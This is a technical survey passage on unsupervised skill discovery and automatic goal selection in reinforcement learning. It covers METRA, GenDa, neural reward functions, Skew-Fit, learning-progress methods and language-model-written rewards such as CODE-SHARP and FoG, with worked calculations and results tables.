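The analysis leaves out a constant in METRA's training rule, ε = 0.001, because it is so small. But this constant caps the credit for steps shorter than the limit, so they can barely make up for long ones. The published rule is therefore stricter than the averaged version. Even so, the measured spread indicates that METRA doesn't guarantee the limit for every step.

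Their second argument is that φ's training is close to an ordinary contrastive method. Write δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) for the change in one step. The mutual information between skills and transitions satisfies

I(S, S′ ; Z) ≥ E[ δ · z ] − E[ log E_z′[ exp(δ · z′) ] ],

where z′ is a randomly drawn code. The first term is METRA's own objective. For small steps, the logarithm in the second is about ‖δ‖² / 2d, where d is the number of dimensions of φ, so it penalises long steps much as METRA's limit does. With d = 2 and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. When Zheng and colleagues trained φ with this bound instead of METRA's objective, the ant's coverage was as good as before.

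METRA, however, rewards the policy with δ · z alone, leaving out the second term. When Zheng and colleagues trained the policy to maximise the full bound, their agent failed to learn useful skills. A small calculation suggests that the second term discourages an untrained agent from moving. At the start of training, the agent's steps have nothing to do with its code, so δ · z averages zero. With the second term included, the average reward is −0.236 for a step of length 1 and zero for standing still.

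Zheng and colleagues interpret the reward without this term as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, which is one mutual information minus another. This interpretation stays within information theory, but it relies on approximations, and the quantity is no longer the mutual information between skills and states. Their experiments show that METRA can train φ without the Wasserstein distance. They also support the main argument for METRA, that maximising mutual information alone gives the policy too little incentive to travel. Both accounts use the same policy reward and some way to stop φ from inflating its steps, and these two ingredients seem to matter most.

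Contrastive successor features (CSF) is a simpler method based on this analysis. It trains φ with the contrastive bound, multiplying the second term by 5, and keeps METRA's policy reward. Its critic predicts the total future change in φ as a vector, ψ(s, a, z), whereas an ordinary critic predicts the total future reward as a single number. The policy then picks actions that make ψ · z large. CSF doesn't need λ or the settings that go with it.

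Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods over ten runs on METRA's five environments and a robot arm with blocks and bins. The methods performed roughly equally on the results that the table doesn't list.

| Test | CSF better | METRA better |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Arm with bins | Four-legged robot |
| Time spent at a chosen goal | Ant | Four-legged robot, humanoid, kitchen (all slightly) |
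| New tasks, using the learned skills | Ant with several goals | Four-legged robot; half-cheetah and humanoid (both slightly) |

CSF is easier to implement than METRA, but it is more sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill code. Changing the form of the score δ · z severely hurt its performance. Neither method worked consistently in a partially observable five-room game whose layout changed between episodes.

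### Less practice and unfamiliar starting points

A skill that covers a lot of ground from one starting point may fail from another. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026; a different group from METRA's, despite the shared name) trained a humanoid with METRA, always starting it at the origin, and found that its skills became erratic when it started elsewhere. The policy had learned to use the humanoid's absolute position, which has little to do with how to walk.

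Their method, GenDa, keeps METRA's reward but gives the policy a different view of the state. A second network compresses the state into a vector ℓ that maximises

I(ℓ ; S) − I(ℓ ; φ(S)).

So ℓ keeps the information that φ leaves out. Since φ mostly captures position, ℓ mostly captures posture. The policy chooses its actions based on ℓ and the skill code.

GenDa also addresses a problem with reusing old experience. Suppose code z once made the robot walk north, but φ has since changed and z now stands for east. The stored walk still carries the label z, so it trains the network on an outdated meaning. GenDa relabels the whole episode with the direction in which it went according to a recent copy of φ:

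z_new = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖.

Relabelling introduces a trivial solution, in which φ could map every episode to the same direction and match every label perfectly. An extra term in the training objective therefore pushes the directions of different episodes apart.

The researchers tested the skills by freezing them and training a controller to choose among them to reach a goal. The table gives success rates, averaged over four runs, for bodies whose observations included their joints. The simulated dog is the most complex, with 226 numbers in its state and 38 in each action.

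| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Four-legged robot, usual start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Four-legged robot, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, usual start | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Dog, random start | 0% | 0% | 53% |

METRA and GenDa do about equally well on the four-legged robot from the usual start, but METRA fails almost completely from random starts, so a lack of good skills doesn't explain its failure. When Park and colleagues removed ℓ from GenDa and let the policy see the full state, the four-legged robot still had high coverage but struggled from random starts. Coverage measured from one starting point is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent can reuse its skills elsewhere.

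GenDa also needed less practice. After 2 million steps instead of 10 million, its humanoid beat both older methods on all four tasks, with 73% success from the usual start and 77% from random starts. In the hard maze, GenDa reached only 14%, so the additional practice still mattered there.

With images, the advantage was smaller. From random starts, the humanoid succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 16% with METRA and 18% with CSF. When plain colours replaced the usual floor, the four-legged robot kept 81% of its coverage with ℓ and 41% without it.

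Hiding position from the policy suits walking, which works the same way everywhere, but could hurt skills that depend on location. Park and colleagues point to another limitation, which GenDa inherits from METRA. Rewarding large distances in time favours large movements over the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

### A hundred skills on a robot dog

Classifier rewards can also produce more varied movement if the designer restricts each classifier's inputs. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) trained 100 skills for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, in 4,096 parallel simulations. It compared four rewards. Three used a single classifier, as in DIAYN, each with different inputs. The fourth averaged the rewards from three classifiers, one given the robot's velocities, one its tilt and one the state of its joints.

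| What the classifier sees | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| Velocity and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocity, tilt and joints | 22.2% |
| Three classifiers, one for each | 58.7% |

The single classifier with the most information gave the lowest coverage, although its reward rose fastest. Most of its skills stood still in different poses. With 100 skills, the reward from one classifier is at most log 100 = 4.61 nats per step, and a robot that holds 100 distinguishable poses reaches that maximum. Under the three-classifier reward, the same poses average only 4.61 / 3 = 1.54 nats if the body stays level and still, because only the classifier for the joints can distinguish the skills. To get a higher reward, the robot also has to vary its speed and tilt.

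The 18.3% improvement reported in the paper is relative to the best single classifier; the absolute difference is 9.1 percentage points. The coverage measure also somewhat favours the new method. The researchers divided each component of velocity and tilt into 50 intervals and counted how many the robot visited, but they left out joint angles, where the standing poses differ most. The measure also doesn't show whether the robot can travel far, or combine a particular speed with a particular tilt.

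The skills also ran on a physical A1, after training with randomised friction, masses, delays and pushes. The paper reports reliable movement but gives no success rates. The robot learned only part of its reward. The researchers added hand-written penalties for collisions, jerky actions and high torque, and chose how to divide the observations among the classifiers.

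## Moving the reward just beyond what the agent can already reach

METRA and its relatives train all their skills together under one fixed objective. An agent can also learn one skill at a time. Once it earns a reward reliably, it moves the reward to states slightly beyond those it already reaches and trains again. Meier and Mujika (2022) built such an agent in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*. Its reward function is a neural network, which it retrains after every skill.

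### Neural reward functions

The reward network R takes an observation and returns a single number. Each round of training has six steps.

1. Train a policy to maximise the current R, and keep the result as a skill.
2. Run that policy from the start for a fixed number of steps, and store the states it visits as negative examples.
3. From wherever the policy ended up, act at random for a fixed number of steps, and store those states as positive examples.
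4. Add the new negative examples to an archive of the negative examples from all earlier skills.
5. Train R towards −a on both sets of negative examples and towards a on the positive ones.
6. Replace any reward below zero with zero, and go back to step 1.

The loss in step 5 averages over each data set separately:

mean over new negatives of (R + a)² + mean over archive of (R + a)² + mean over positives of (R − a)².

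Suppose a state makes up a share n of the new negatives, m of the archive and p of the positives. A network flexible enough to fit every state on its own then settles at

R = a (p − n − m) / (p + n + m).

If the state is equally common in all three sets, R = −a/3, which step 6 changes to zero. The reward is positive only if a state's share of the random steps exceeds the sum of its shares of the two negative sets. With a = 5, a state that makes up 6% of the positives and 1% of each negative set has a reward of 5 × 4/8 = 2.5. A state that only the random steps reached has the full reward of 5. Without step 6, the agent could also improve its score by moving from very negative states to slightly less negative ones.

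The lamp that flickers at random in the five-cell corridor would not attract this agent, because it is on equally often in the positive and negative examples. States reached by luck are harder to exclude, because a state becomes a positive example as soon as random actions have led there. Tarbouriech and colleagues rejected this weak sense of "reachable".

As the archive grows, it also does less to keep old states from being rewarded again. A state that made up 4% of one skill's negatives makes up only 0.1% of an archive of 40 equal batches, so it can become rewarding again if random steps lead back to it.

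### A maze that random exploration cannot cross

Each new reward lies close to the last one but may be hundreds of steps from the start, so a policy trained from scratch would never find it. Meier and Mujika pass on knowledge from one skill to the next in three ways. The new agent inherits the old value network, which predicts future reward and so already favours the right region. It also inherits the policy network, but with the last layer reset so that the agent acts at random again while keeping the features it has learned. In part of the training, the old policy starts each episode and acts for a random number of steps before the new one takes over.

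The test used a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to cross a danger zone, where moving up, moving down or staying still ends the episode. By the paper's calculation, random actions would need about 7·10²⁷ episodes on average to reach the bottom-right corner. The agent's skills reached it after roughly 40 rounds. At 123 million steps per skill, that is about 4.9 billion steps, or 20 million full-length episodes.

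To see which kind of transfer mattered, they gave the same sequence of reward functions to agents that each lacked one of the three. The complete agent solved every reward function in all three repeats. On average, the agent got stuck after 29.3 reward functions without the inherited policy features, 18.7 without the inherited value network, and 19 without the guiding policy. These figures show that the maze requires all three mechanisms, but not which matters most, because the spread between repeats was around ten.

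A policy that varies its actions collects more varied negative examples, so the reward moves further in each round, but a policy that is too random never reaches a distant reward. Meier and Mujika therefore gave the agent a small bonus for random actions everywhere and a larger one in states that give reward. With this change, the skills covered every state of the maze in every run.

### Running without being asked to run

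On three simulated bodies, the agent learned 50 skills from all its joint angles and speeds, without seeing its position on the ground. The half-cheetah learned front flips, the ant learned to run in various directions, and the humanoid learned to run and to hop on one leg. Meier and Mujika then picked the skill that scored best on the standard running reward and measured how long an agent trained directly on that reward took to match it.

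| Body | Best skill's score | Steps to match it from scratch | Steps to learn the 50 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,094 | 340,000 | 500 million |
| Ant | 2,506 | 1.2 million | 500 million |
| Humanoid | 9,092 | 55 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid's 55 million is an underestimate, because three of the ten comparison runs had not caught up after 100 million steps and were averaged in as 100 million. Even so, learning the skills took about 18 times as much practice as learning to run directly. For the half-cheetah the ratio was about 1,500, and its score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1,130) that some runs can't have found much. The approach therefore saves practice only if the agent can reuse the skills for many later tasks.

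Meier and Mujika also calculated the mutual information between the skill and the body's forward speed, which they divided into 1,000 intervals. Two of the comparison methods, random network distillation (RND) and Disagreement, reward novelty. RND rewards states where the agent fails to predict the output of a fixed random network, and Disagreement rewards states where several learned predictors differ. Each method normally produces a single policy, so they used snapshots of that policy taken during training as its skills.

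| Method | Input to the reward | Half-cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural reward functions | Full observation | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| DIAYN | Full observation | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| DADS | Full observation | – | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| RND | Full observation | – | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement | Full observation | – | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| DIAYN | Horizontal velocity only | 1.82 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
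| Goal-conditioned policy | Horizontal velocity only | 1.63 | 1.22 | 0.77 |

DIAYN and DADS do badly with the full observation because a few joint angles are enough to tell the skills apart. Neural reward functions avoid this problem because a pose stops earning reward once a skill has held it. On the half-cheetah, though, DIAYN did better when a designer specified that velocity mattered.

The novelty rewards had mixed results against the neural rewards. On the humanoid's running task, the best snapshot from Disagreement scored 10,107, more than the best neural-reward skill. On the ant, Disagreement scored −170 and RND 9, compared with 2,506 for the neural-reward skill. Meier and Mujika suggest that a humanoid falls over unless it moves in specific ways, which stops a novelty-seeking policy from drifting, while a stable ant can keep reaching new positions by flailing. They had also tuned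 both novelty methods to vary forward speed, which encourages running.

### Lost lives and dead ends

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent sees only the screen, and the easiest new state to reach was one with fewer lives. Random actions often lose a life, which changes the counter on the screen, so the positive examples showed fewer lives than the negative ones. The agent therefore learned to lose all its spare lives before exploring. This took the first 100 to 200 steps of each episode, and any further mistake ended the game. Meier and Mujika solved this by cropping the counter out of the image.

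With that change, the agent could collect the key, open a door, avoid enemies and visit four rooms after learning a few hundred skills, all without seeing the score. Some rewards depended on the order of events. For one skill, the agent got no reward for standing on the ladder until it had killed the skull that patrols the floor. But progress was slow. The first room alone has hundreds of different things to do, and reaching a new room could take several days of computing.

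Each reward starts from the end of the latest skill, so the search goes deep before it goes wide. The life counter is one example of this weakness. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent explored only one of the first room's two exits. In a T-shaped maze, it reached the end of one arm, then returned and explored the other, perhaps because the diluted archive let it earn reward for old squares again. When Meier and Mujika added lines that the agent could cross only once per episode, it got permanently stuck behind one of them. They suggest keeping several starting points for the search. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for an agent that already has a task. It keeps a set of states at the edge of the agent's experience and sends the agent to one of them before it tries to reach the task's goal.

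### Practising rare states

An agent with a goal-conditioned policy can choose any state it has seen as its next goal, so it doesn't have to follow a single path outwards. DISCERN chose goals at random from its buffer, so states the agent visited often also became frequent goals. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) counteracts this by favouring rare states.

DISCERN dropped the term H(G), the variety of the goals, from its objective. Skew-Fit raises it by fitting a model q(s) of how common each state is, and giving each stored state the weight

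w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0.

Suppose 90 of an agent's last 100 states were in the first room, 9 in the doorway and 1 in the second room. With α = 0, the second room is the goal 1% of the time. With α = −0.5 this rises to 7%, and with α = −1 each place is the goal a third of the time. As the agent practises on these goals, small errors carry it to a few new states, and the next model gives those states a high weight.

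Pong and colleagues prove that the goals approach an even spread over all possible states, even if the agent doesn't know in advance which states are possible. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a policy that has some chance of reaching every state, and final states at least as varied as the goals. Even if the model q is inexact, some α close enough to zero will increase the variety of goals, as long as q's log-probabilities are positively correlated with the true ones.

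In a labyrinth where a simulated ant had to walk to given positions, only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other methods, including DISCERN's way of choosing goals, mostly set goals near the start. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a ball, most other methods picked up the ball about as rarely late in training as after the first 100,000 steps. With Skew-Fit, the arm saw the ball in the air a few times, set that as a goal, and began lifting it more often. A real robot using Skew-Fit learned to open a door from camera images alone. It opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, while the same system without Skew-Fit began to open it only after five hours.

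Skew-Fit adds a second learning problem, fitting the model q. Errors in q matter most for the rarest states, because a probability near zero produces a very large weight. Rarity is also a poor measure of what an agent can do. In the corridor with ten random lamps, almost every pattern of lamps is rare, so Skew-Fit would have the agent practise patterns it can't influence.

### Goals that succeed some of the time

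An agent can use its own success rate to avoid impossible goals. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) train an agent on goals that its current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent would rarely get a reward for harder goals and has little left to learn from easier ones.

After each round of practice, the Goal GAN method labels each goal as suitable or unsuitable based on the share of attempts that succeeded. One network learns to recognise suitable goals, and a second learns to generate goals that the first accepts. One-third of the goals come from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach them.

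About 20% of the generated goals were at the right difficulty, but this share held steady as the agent improved. In a maze with several branching paths, a simulated point went from reaching 1.4% of the possible goals to 98% in 100 rounds. With an ant in a U-shaped maze, an agent trained with Goal GAN learned faster than one that drew goals evenly from the whole space. It learned almost as fast as one that tested random goals and kept only the suitable ones, a method that needs far more attempts. An agent rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal learned to stand still.

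Pong and colleagues tested a version of Goal GAN in their labyrinth, where it made little progress. The two results are compatible because the mazes and learning algorithms differ, but they suggest that being able to reach nearby goals half of the time doesn't always lead an agent to explore farther. Goal GAN also needs several attempts per goal to estimate a success rate, and a designer still has to define the goals (here, positions on the floor) and what counts as reaching them.

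When outcomes depend partly on chance, a success rate near the target doesn't always mean the agent can still improve. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) compares three ways to choose goals: evenly, by novelty, and by how close the success rate is to a target. In Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways, the best possible success rate for some squares is close to the target. With the success-rate rule, the agent kept practising those squares after it had found the best policy, and it did worse than with the other two rules. In a similar grid without slipping, agents using any of the three rules found the best route slightly sooner than an agent trained on the task's reward.

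Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, changes when the agent measures difficulty. The agent gets several episodes at the same goal, without being told what the goal is, and has to work it out from the rewards. Difficulty is

d(g) = 1 − success rate over the last K of H episodes,

so a goal that the agent fails at first but masters by the end counts as easy. Measuring this for every candidate would take many episodes, so a network predicts d from past results. A separate search policy earns the predicted difficulty of each state it visits, which leads it to hard goals, and the agent trains on those that fall within a chosen range.

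In grid worlds with up to six rooms and hidden rules about how objects interact, this method, ULEE, adapted to new tasks better than both DIAYN and alternative ways of choosing goals. ULEE still has the problem of chance, because a goal that even the best policy reaches only half the time keeps a difficulty of 0.5 however much the agent practices. During training, the system that chooses and rewards goals also has access to the full state of the world, but the policy doesn't.

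### Learning progress

A goal that stays at 50% for ever can be told apart from one that is rising through 50% by watching the change. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, compare an agent's success rate over its latest tests of a type of goal with the rate over the same number of earlier tests. The difference is its learning progress, LP. The agent picks among N types of goal with probability

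p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ |LPⱼ|.

The first term makes sure the agent occasionally tries every type of goal. Suppose there are four types, ε = 0.4, and the agent is steady at reaching, improving by 0.3 at pushing, still failing at lifting and getting worse by 0.1 at stacking. It then chooses pushing 55% of the time, stacking 25%, and reaching and lifting 10% each. Because of the absolute value, a skill that is getting worse also gets extra practice.

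In the experiments, a simulated arm learned to reach, then to push a cube, then to lift and stack. When its success at lifting dropped partway through, it went back to practicing it. Colas and colleagues also tested recovery by shifting the arm's perception of one cube. Agents that chose goals by learning progress recovered 95% of their earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose at random took 78,000. The advantage grew as they added impossible goals, such as pushing moving cubes that were out of reach.

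To do this, the agent has to set aside 10% of its episodes for testing itself. Its estimates also lag, so it keeps practising things it has mastered and is slow to notice when something has become learnable.

When success rates are estimated from few attempts, noise can look like progress. If a goal's true success rate stays at 50%, two sets of ten attempts will differ by 0.18 on average by chance, and two sets of a hundred by 0.06. A goal that always succeeds or always fails shows no difference, so the formula gives higher scores to goals with random outcomes, though more data reduces this bias. Noisy estimates also caused the agents of Nisioti and colleagues, whose success depended on a partner, to fail.

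Running more tests becomes impractical as the number of goals grows. With 10,000 goals, ten tests of each would take 100,000 episodes, and the agent would have to repeat them regularly. An agent can instead update its estimate for a goal only when it practises that goal, but then it misses any progress that came from practising other goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for an agent built on a language model, whose goals are sentences in a text game. A copy of the model learns to predict the chance of success at any goal. Because similar sentences have similar internal representations, one result also updates the estimates for related goals. Learning progress is the difference between the current prediction and that of an older copy.

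The agent mastered every goal in the game. Agents with the older estimates did so only if experts had sorted the goals into groups beforehand. But the predictor has to keep learning. When Gaven and colleagues froze the language model inside it, results were poor. It also relies on goals with similar descriptions being similarly difficult, which may not be true when two almost identical instructions require very different actions.

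A classifier-based agent can also use learning progress to choose which skills to practise. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (2024) measures how much the skill classifier improves while the agent runs a skill. The classifier gives each skill z a probability q(z | s) in state s. The error is 1 − q(z | s) for the skill in use and q(z | s) for every other skill. Suppose the agent runs skill 1 of four, and the probabilities change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The errors fall by 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so skill 1's credit is the average fall, 0.15. The agent then picks skills with more credit more often.

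Unlike the learned choice of skills in Variational Intrinsic Control, this rule doesn't deprive the weaker skills of training, because a skill that the classifier recognises perfectly has no error left to reduce. The errors take little extra computation, since the agent trains the classifier anyway. But they measure only whether the skills are distinguishable, so they don't push the agent to travel further.

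### Throwing out bad goals

None of these rules asks directly whether the agent causes the outcome. Bagaria and Schaul (2023), in *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals*, test for this before the agent practises anything. A designer supplies a long list of yes-or-no features, called proto-goals, such as whether a certain word appears in a game's messages. The agent removes a proto-goal if

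- it has never seen the feature occur,
- no state in a sample of its memory gives it a fair chance of making the feature occur, or
- a policy that tries to avoid the feature meets it about as often as a policy that seeks it.

The last test rules out the lamp in the corridor. In a taxi game, the same test ruled out the passenger's destination, which the taxi can't change, but kept the passenger's location once the agent had learned to pick up passengers.

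Estimating two policies for each of thousands of features could take more compute than training the agent. Bagaria and Schaul instead run a simple linear method about ten times a minute on a small sample of the agent's memory. The estimates are accurate enough to discard many bad goals. But the control test averages over states, so it could reject a feature that the agent can influence only from a few unusual states.

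The agent scores each surviving goal g by adding the average task reward it received when it achieved g to a novelty score, 1/√N(g), where N(g) is the number of times it has achieved g. It samples several goals that score well on novelty and pursues the one it is most likely to reach from its current state. When it succeeds at two goals more than 60% of the time, it adds their combination to the list. For example, it combines "have the key" and "be at the door" into "be at the door with the key".

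Bagaria and Schaul tried this on a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the player has to push a word into place to create a rule for winning and then touch the right block. The agent first learned to move around, then to move words, then to combine the two, and it solved the puzzle. Agent57, a strong exploration method that rewards novelty, made no progress in the same 200 million frames, though unlike their agent, it was not given a list of features.

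The agent also needed the task's reward. When it pursued only its own goals during training, it never solved the puzzle in tests. It did best when it followed the task reward 10% of the time.

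## Using language models and human feedback to choose rewards worth learning

The rules in the previous section favour goals that are new, learnable or under the agent's control, but most such goals interest no one, and some are unsafe. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated cheetah with METRA. It rolled more than half of the time when it observed its joints, and flipped over in more than 70% of episodes when it observed images. METRA rewards distance, which an agent can cover by rolling as well as by running. A real robot that moved this way could damage itself.

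The agent can't learn from its own experience that people prefer running, so recent methods get this information from language models, labelled clips of behaviour or a list of the variables that matter.

### Rewards written as programs

In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) have a language model write each reward as a short Python program. Each program contains a success test and an ordered list of preconditions. Each precondition is paired with another program, which takes over if the precondition doesn't hold.

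Take the program for making a stone pickaxe in Craftax-Classic, a simplified version of the Craftax game. Its success test checks whether the agent has a stone pickaxe. The preconditions are that the agent has wood, has stone and is standing near a crafting table. An agent that starts with nothing goes through these stages:

1. It has no wood, so the program for mining wood takes over. The agent gets a reward when it collects some.
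2. It now has wood but no stone, so control passes to the program for mining stone. That program requires a wooden pickaxe, so it calls the program for making one, which in turn needs wood and a crafting table.
3. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it gets a reward for mining stone.
4. If making the wooden pickaxe used up the wood, the first precondition fails again and the agent goes back for more.
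5. When the agent has wood and stone and is near a table, all the preconditions hold. The original program becomes active and pays a reward when the agent makes the stone pickaxe.

The system repeats this check at every step of the game. The policy receives the state and the name of the active program, but not the chain of programs that led to it. An agent that can already mine stone therefore only has to learn the last step of making the pickaxe. Rewards are larger for skills the agent performs badly. For a skill with success rate ρ, the reward is about 1/ρ, capped at 10, so it is 2 for a skill that succeeds half the time and 1 for a skill that always succeeds.

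The archive of programs grows in rounds.

1. The language model reads the game's source code, the existing programs with their success rates, and earlier proposals that failed. It proposes ten new skills, in categories drawn at random from a preset list.
2. It turns the proposals into code.
3. Acting as a judge, it picks up to two that look correct, feasible and new.
4. A copy of the agent trains on the archive plus the new programs. A program joins the archive only if its success rate rises by more than five percentage points.
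5. The language model also rewrites an existing program, choosing weak ones more often. The new version replaces the old one if the current agent does better with it.

Step 4 is a one-off test of learning progress. Step 5 needs no training, because editing a program's preconditions only changes the order in which the agent uses its existing skills. The language model isn't involved while the agent plays.

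### What the programs taught

Bornemann and colleagues compared CODE-SHARP with two earlier methods that use language models to propose goals. ELLM rewards the agent when a description of what it just did resembles a suggested goal, and OMNI writes each task as a fixed sequence of conditions. They also tested "flat" programs, which list every step in advance instead of calling other programs. The table gives the average success rate on human-defined goals, with the median in brackets.

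| Environment | CODE-SHARP | Flat programs | OMNI | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic (22 goals) | 67% (95%) | 44% (39%) | 39% (16%) | 40% (8%) |
| XLand-MiniGrid, a grid with changing rules (20 goals) | 62% (79%) | 23% (6%) | 19% (2%) | 45% (30%) |
| AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen (98 goals) | 56% (67%) | 44% (33%) | 20% (0%) | 22% (0%) |

The CODE-SHARP paper's main result on Craftax-Classic is a sixfold improvement in the median. The average improved only 1.7 times, because the older methods did well on the easy goals and failed at nearly all the rest. CODE-SHARP did better on goals that require long sequences of steps. Its agent made iron pickaxes and swords about 95% of the time and mined diamonds 16% of the time, while the ELLM and OMNI agents never did any of these. But it defeated zombies in only 14% of attempts, compared with 97% for ELLM, and it never managed to sleep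 and wake up, which ELLM's agent did 85% of the time.

The flat programs scored lower because they lack the check at every step and because the language model makes more mistakes when it has to write out a whole sequence. Weaker skills can't explain the difference, since they ran on the same trained agent.

In a longer run on a larger version of the game, the archive grew to about 90 programs. One of them rewarded the agent for walking to the edge of the lit area in a dark mine. A later program used it as a precondition for placing a torch there, so the agent explored the mine by alternating between the two. To test the skills, a language model wrote plans that called them in sequence for four long tasks. All the agents had a minimum health level that kept them from dying early. CODE-SHARP's agent scored 50.5, against 47.9 for an agent that had trained on the game's own rewards and then on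 each task. CODE-SHARP's agent also had a planner that the other agent lacked, but the planner contributed little by itself, since the same plans scored 14.1 with flat programs.

The score fell to 31.9 without a rule for seizing rare opportunities. When the agent finishes a skill, this rule favours new targets whose preconditions already hold but are hard to achieve. If the agent is holding iron, for example, the rule favours practising skills that use it.

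Some of the programs reward the wrong thing. Bornemann and colleagues found that 9.6% of the skills admitted in Craftax-Classic had faulty success tests, all of them for killing monsters. The programs counted a monster as dead when it disappeared, but monsters also disappear when the agent moves away from them. The learning test in step 4 can't catch this kind of error, because an agent can get better at making monsters disappear without killing them.

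### Practising what works about half the time

A language model can also write the agent's behaviour directly as code. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a robot system in which language models propose tasks, write the control code, check the result and diagnose failures. The system starts with 13 basic functions, such as finding an object in an image, planning a grasp and closing the gripper. When an attempt succeeds, it saves the useful parts of the code as new functions. Each skill is therefore a piece of code, and the system trains no neural policy.

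During play, a language model suggests several tasks, and the robot tries the one with the highest score:

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r).

The second factor depends on r, the average estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. It is 1 for r = 0.5 and 0.36 for r = 0.1 or r = 0.9, so the robot prefers tasks that use half-mastered skills. Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the combinations of object and skill in the task, where n is the number of earlier attempts. A combination tried eight times has a novelty of 1/3. Because novelty falls with each attempt, the robot does not practise forever on a task that succeeds half the time by pure chance, as it could under some rules based on success rate alone.

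For r, the system uses a cautious estimate (the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval), so that one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable. In one round, the robot had a choice of four new tasks:

| Task | r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Open a drawer further | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift a tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put a cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

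The lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 attempts, a raw rate of 0.42, which the cautious estimate reduced to 0.19. The robot chose the tissue box and failed four times. The system then wrote a new function that moves the grasp towards the object's centre.

The estimate for opening drawers looks far too high, since the complete system succeeded at only 20% of opening tasks in later tests. Such an error means the robot gets little practice at a task it hasn't mastered.

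### What play added

After 50 rounds of play in a simulator, Zhang and colleagues froze the library of functions and gave the robot 60 new tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO-PRO. They tested the library with both CaP-Agent0, an existing language-model agent that writes robot code, and RATs with its full team of planners and checkers.

| Success rate | No play | Random tasks | Tasks chosen by RATs |
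|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Full RATs system | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

The paper reports a gain of 20.6 percentage points for RATs over CaP-Agent0, but most of this comes from the planners and checkers. Play adds 9 points with CaP-Agent0 and 8 with RATs. Random practice adds only about 2, so the choice of tasks matters. The experiment doesn't show how much of play's advantage over random practice is due to the formula, since the language model's suggestions also differ from random tasks.

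Play used about 30 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. When CaP-Agent0 instead used the same amount of extra computing for more attempts at each test task, it reached 26.0%, compared with 32.3% with the play library.

On MolmoSpaces, a second set of simulated tasks, play raised the full system's success rate from 32.8% to 38.0%, but success at picking up objects fell from 45% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues warn that a saved skill can hurt performance on tasks it doesn't fit. In a different simulator, the library from LIBERO-PRO also raised CaP-Agent0's success rate from 40.3% to 49.1%.

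The evidence from physical robots is more limited. With the LIBERO-PRO library, a robot picked and placed cubes successfully in 31 of 80 trials, compared with 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is more convincing evidence for skills from MolmoSpaces, which raised combined successes on two harder tasks from 2 to 15 out of 60.

### Scoring states with a foundation model

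A lighter form of guidance keeps METRA's reward and reduces it in states that people wouldn't want. Yang and colleagues do this in FoG, short for "foundation model guided". (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model.) FoG's reward is

r = f(s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where f is 1 for a desirable state and α, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, for an undesirable one. The rest is METRA's reward for moving in the direction z.

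If the agent observes its joints, a language model writes f once, before training. The language model was asked for a test of whether the cheetah has flipped over, and it chose the angle of the body from the list of observations and set the limit at 90 degrees. If the agent sees images, FoG uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP compares the image with two sentences, one for a robot that has flipped over and one for a robot that stands normally, and f depends on which sentence matches the image better.

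When learning from images, FoG's cheetah flipped less than any other agent that covered a similar distance. FoG also worked for postures that are hard to define. Ten people watched videos of humanoids and picked FoG's as the more "twisted" 90% of the time. When a string held the humanoid upright, they judged FoG's posture more like running 70% of the time.

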